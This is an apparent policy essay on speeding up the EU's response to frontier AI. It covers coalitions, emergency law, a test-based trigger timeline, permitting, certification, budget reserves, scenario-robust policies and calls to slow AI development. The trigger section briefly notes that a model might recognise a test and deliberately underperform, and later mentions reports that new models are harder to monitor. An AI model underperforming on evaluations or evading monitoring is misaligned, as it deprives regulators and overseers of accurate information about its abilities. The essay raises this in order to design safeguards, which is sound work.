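A group of willing governments can act without waiting for all 27 EU members. *Europe in the Age of AI* proposes forming one through the European Political Community, a forum for the leaders of EU members and other countries, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. EU leaders are at least paying attention to AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton briefed them there in November 2026.

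The forum has no budget and cannot pass laws, so it would be most useful for agreeing a common position, such as what to ask of American laboratories. To pass a joint law, at least nine member states can use enhanced cooperation, an EU procedure that binds only those taking part. This can be slow. In December 2010, a group of countries asked to use it to create a common European patent, which companies could not get until June 2023. A joint purchase is easier, and 18 countries are already buying gigafactory time together.

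The main objection to coalitions is that they could divide the single market and leave smaller countries behind. If a few countries secured access to a restricted cyber model, attackers might turn to banks in the others as easier targets. A coalition could address this objection by letting other countries join later on the same terms, as enhanced cooperation requires.

All 27 governments can also act together quickly in an emergency. In July 2022, as Russia was cutting gas supplies, the Commission proposed a law asking member states to use 15% less gas. The Council adopted it 16 days later under Article 122, which allows economic measures in response to severe supply difficulties. The reduction was voluntary but would become compulsory if the Council declared a "Union alert".

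A sudden loss of AI models or chips might justify similar measures if hospitals or banks depended on them. The Council could, for example, give essential services priority in European data centres, but it could not make an American company restore its model. The procedure would also be poorly suited to a dangerous model that anyone could still buy, because nothing would be in short supply.

### A trigger, from measurement to action

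The gas law shows how governments can agree on a response before they need it. An AI trigger would work similarly, but a test result would start the response. Some AI companies already have such rules in their safety policies. If a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, the company is supposed to strengthen its security or safeguards before going further.

Suppose the EU set a trigger for when a model completes a long simulated cyberattack in at least half of its attempts. The table shows who could act under current law. The days listed are invented targets.

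| Day | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A test shows that the model has reached the threshold | The UK institute, ENISA or the developer |
| 2 | Experts send the AI Office a qualified alert | The AI Act's scientific panel |
| 3 | Officials inform the AI Board and ask the developer for documents and access | The AI Office |
| 3 | Security teams warn companies and public bodies | ENISA and national cybersecurity agencies |
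| 7 | Hospitals and power companies receive deadlines for installing urgent fixes | National authorities, under the NIS2 directive |
| 10 | Defenders get supercomputer time to look for flaws | EuroHPC JU, under its crisis access rules |
| 30 | Officials decide whether to demand safeguards or restrict the model in the EU | The Commission, after evaluating it |

Most of the legal powers already exist, but they lack deadlines. The scientific panel may send an alert and the Commission may act on it, but neither has to do so by a set date. The Commission could adopt an internal protocol within months that sets deadlines for its own staff, but the panel and national authorities would have to agree to theirs. The panel would also need a way to approve alerts between meetings, since it held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel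 holds second regular meeting*.

This trigger would have gone off on 13 May 2026, when the UK institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed one of its simulations in 6 of 10 attempts. The Commission published its cybersecurity plan 55 days later. The trigger might have brought forward the warnings and the deadlines for fixes by most of those 55 days. It would have helped the AI Office less, because the office could not yet compel a developer to cooperate.

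Ten attempts are too few for a decision with large consequences. If a model's true success rate is 30%, it has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times out of ten. If its rate is 60%, it has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. With 40 attempts and a threshold of 20, these chances fall to below 1% and about 7% respectively, assuming that the attempts are independent. More attempts require more money and computing time, but they might delay the decision by only a few days.

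A more serious objection is that a test can measure the wrong thing. A model might recognise the test and do worse than it could, or a developer might train it to stay just below the threshold. Tests also go out of date, as METR's longest tasks did. Officials can guard against these problems by using several tests, keeping some secret and letting the panel raise an alert even if no threshold has been reached. They can also start with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as having hospitals install a security update early. Wrongly taking a model off the market would do its company far more harm, so the example puts restrictions last and leaves them to human judgement.

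A trigger could also prompt a change in the rules, such as a new compute threshold in the AI Act. The Commission can already make that change through a delegated act, which takes effect after a period for objections. Some EU laws let an urgent delegated act apply at once, but the Commission must repeal it if Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act has no such procedure. Adding one would require an amendment, and the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took about eight months.

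### Building and approving sooner

In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* in September, von der Leyen (2026) promised new proposals to speed up permits. She also said that the EU installed more than 80 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, while six times as much was still waiting for a grid connection. A data centre that gets its building permit quickly could still end up waiting for the same transformers and engineers as these renewable projects.

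The Centre for Future Generations proposes "special compute zones", where simpler permits would attract private investment without much public money. Authorities could study the effects on water, wildlife and neighbours once for a whole zone, then check each project against that study. EU law already does something similar for renewable energy in designated "acceleration areas", where authorities normally have 12 months to decide on an onshore project.

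The renewables law also shows how long this approach can take, because governments had 27 months after it took effect to designate all the areas. If the EU passed a similar law for data centres in mid-2027, the zones might be ready in autumn 2029 and the first permits might be issued a year later. A site that took 18 months to build would then open in spring 2032. National governments can start earlier, as Britain did when it designated five AI Growth Zones in about a year.

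Residents may object that they have less say over individual sites. They could take part when the government chose the zone, but many people pay no attention until a developer wants to build next door. A fair scheme would therefore need a well-publicised consultation at the start and a full review of any project with larger effects than the original study covered.

Certification is often the slow step for AI products. *Europe in the Age of AI* proposes clear rules and fast-track approval for sectors such as healthcare, energy, manufacturing and finance, and Snabe also wants faster certification. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to help doctors read scans, and each new version takes nine months to approve. At the median release pace of early 2026, the model's developer would release about four successors in that time.

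Critics of fast-track approval fear that unsafe products will reach patients. Regulators could reduce that risk by approving in advance the kinds of changes a company may make and the tests each new version must pass. The AI Act already allows such planned changes for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Replacing the whole underlying model would be harder to plan for and should probably still require a new review.

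A budget reserve could speed up projects that officials cannot yet foresee. Parliament and national governments would set money aside for AI in the 2028–2034 budget and choose the projects later, perhaps in 2030 and 2032. This makes sense when the likely loss from choosing too early is greater than the loss from waiting. If there is a probability *q* that an early choice proves wrong, a wrong choice wastes a share *s* of its value, and waiting costs a share *w*, holding the money back is worthwhile if

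qs > w.

For AI chips, officials might guess that *q* is 50% and *s* is 60%. Waiting would then be worthwhile as long as it lost less than 30% of the value. For a grid connection, *q* might be 10% and *s* 30%, so waiting would not be worthwhile even if it lost only 5%. On these invented figures, the EU should fund grid connections now and choose chips later.

Governments might be tempted to spend the reserve on other emergencies, such as a flood or war. The budget could prevent this by restricting the reserve to AI, and it could keep some parliamentary control by giving Parliament a few weeks to reject each release of money.

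### Twenty options for five futures

Reserves and triggers are useful when nobody knows how AI will develop. The Centre for Future Generations instead looked for policies that would work in all five of its scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens to AI | What Europe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows, and freely available models spread | The ability to put existing AI to use |
| Big AI | A few companies control the best systems | Alternatives to those companies |
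| Arms Race | The US and China compete, and supply restrictions tighten | Economic strength and room for manoeuvre |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident leads to international agreements | Technical expertise to bring to the talks |
| Takeoff | AI fully automates its own research | Capacity that is already in place |

The researchers began with more than 40 policies. Evaluators rated each for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and stated how confident they were in recommending it. They also chose their ten favourites. The Centre for Future Generations kept 20 policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to evaluators' confidence and top-ten choices. It marked a policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious risks in a particular scenario.

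One of the 20 options is a unified capital market. European pension funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9% for American funds. Easier investment across borders would help start-ups adopt existing AI in the Plateau scenario and help Europe pay for its own capacity in Arms Race. The evaluators rated this option very urgent but also very difficult and politically unlikely, so it would do little to speed up Europe's response in the next year or two.

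AI-powered defence of critical infrastructure is easier to start. A power company needs protection from cheap, widely available hacking tools in the Plateau scenario and from hostile states in the Arms Race scenario. It might need different tools in each scenario, but it would need trained staff and an accurate list of its machines in all of them.

A third option is to develop technology for checking whether countries and companies keep their promises on AI, such as chip tracking and records that nobody can secretly alter. This would be most valuable in Diplomacy, because the US and China might trust a European inspector more than they trust each other. In Plateau, the same records could help regulators check ordinary companies.

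The scores depend on the evaluators' judgement and on which futures the researchers imagined. All five scenarios assume that AI keeps improving at least somewhat, and none is mainly about a financial crash or a long public backlash. The Centre for Future Generations also warns governments against picking only their favourite options, because many depend on one another. This weakens the case for calling the options robust, since even a policy that works in every future may need several others alongside it. A government that adopts only a tenth of the list, as the EU did with Draghi's in the first year, may gain very little.

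### Slowing the frontier

If European institutions cannot respond much faster, Europe would benefit from slower AI progress. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged laboratories to "pace the frontier". He wanted them to slow the growth of capabilities, let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and seek an exemption from US antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had already put much of what Amodei proposed into law in August 2025.

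Four days later, von der Leyen adopted Amodei's phrase in her State of the Union speech. She said that company leaders thought it was time to slow down on "self-recursive models", meaning AI that improves itself, and that Europe should be equally clear. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main laboratories and more work with like-minded partners on model evaluation and early warning. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she gave no date for the meeting and named no companies.

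A slowdown in frontier development would have the same effect on the gap as faster institutions, because the growth of METR's time horizon during a delay depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. In the almost 16 months between the Commission's action plan and the gigafactory call, the horizon grows about 14-fold if it doubles every 129 days. If the Commission had taken eight months, or the doubling time had been 258 days, the growth would have been less than fourfold. However, each reform shortens one kind of delay, while a slowdown would give every European institution more time.

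The EU has little power to slow frontier AI development. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but it cannot limit training in California. A laboratory there could therefore stop releasing models in Europe and keep improving them.

EU competition law may be more useful. If rival AI laboratories agreed to delay their models, they might break the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition, even if the United States exempted them from its own antitrust law. The Commission enforces the EU ban and can tell companies in advance that it will not object. In April 2020 it gave such an assurance to makers of generic medicines so that they could cooperate to prevent shortages during the pandemic. It could do the same for a narrow safety agreement within weeks. But a pause can also protect the companies that are ahead, so the Commission would need to set an end date and forbid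 any agreement on prices or customers.

Other companies might not take part. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, unlike the heads of OpenAI and xAI, opposed Amodei's call, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely. US officials warned that a slowdown could help China. OpenAI's two pauses in August and September show that a company can stop some of its work, but each lasted two weeks or less.

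European reactions were mixed. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics in the European Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are based elsewhere. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, welcomed von der Leyen's directness. He added in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and had no answer for a system that could not be shown to remain under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface thought Europe could help govern frontier AI without leading its development, if it kept enough technical expertise to judge the laboratories' work.

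Since then the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Three European organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have written an open letter (summarised by Uuk) asking the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want officials to check what companies report about compute use and test results, and want EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Von der Leyen hopes to discuss global rules with the new US Congress, but has said this will take time.

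### Speed and legitimacy

The Commission's advisers recommend that the pace of AI development depend on the risk. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors accept that lower-risk uses may develop faster. They want stronger tests, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also oppose weakening existing laws and want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it.

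Their advice isn't binding, and it is easier to apply to products than to frontier models. A translation service and a hacking agent can run on the same model. Regulators could let the translation service launch quickly, but they would still have to decide how carefully to test the model.

Shorter procedures can also produce worse decisions. In a consultation, a hospital can explain that a new rule would stop it from using a safe scanner. Parliamentary debate makes ministers defend their choices in public and gives people who would lose from a law a chance to change it. A rights review can protect people who have no lobbyists. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that scored them for risk. The scandal brought down the government in 2021, and some families waited years for compensation.

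Shortcuts can also lead to legal disputes. Article 122 leaves Parliament without a vote, and in 2025 Parliament took the Council to court for using it to set up a €150 billion defence loan scheme. Later that year, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission prepared several urgent proposals, including one to simplify rules on corporate sustainability. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen was praising guardrails while the Commission worked with the technology industry to remove them.

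Dropping these checks would often save little time. Some of the longest delays, including the late AI Act standards and ENISA's wait for Mythos, had little to do with democratic scrutiny. The Commission's public consultations on new laws normally last 12 weeks, while the AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models took effect 51 months after the Act was proposed. The AI Office is now consulting on a template that public bodies and some companies will use to assess how high-risk AI affects people's rights. The consultation ends in January 2027 and the duty to carry out these assessments starts that December, so cancelling the consultation would not make the duty start sooner.

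Specialist staff, an AGI Preparedness Report and regular briefings avoid the problem because they take no decisions away from anyone. Triggers can avoid most of it if Parliament and the public debate the response beforehand, when there is time to disagree. Special zones and fast-track approvals carry a greater risk, especially if governments remove checks rather than move them to an earlier stage. Emergency powers carry the greatest risk, but they are easier to defend if each measure expires after a few months unless Parliament agrees to extend it.
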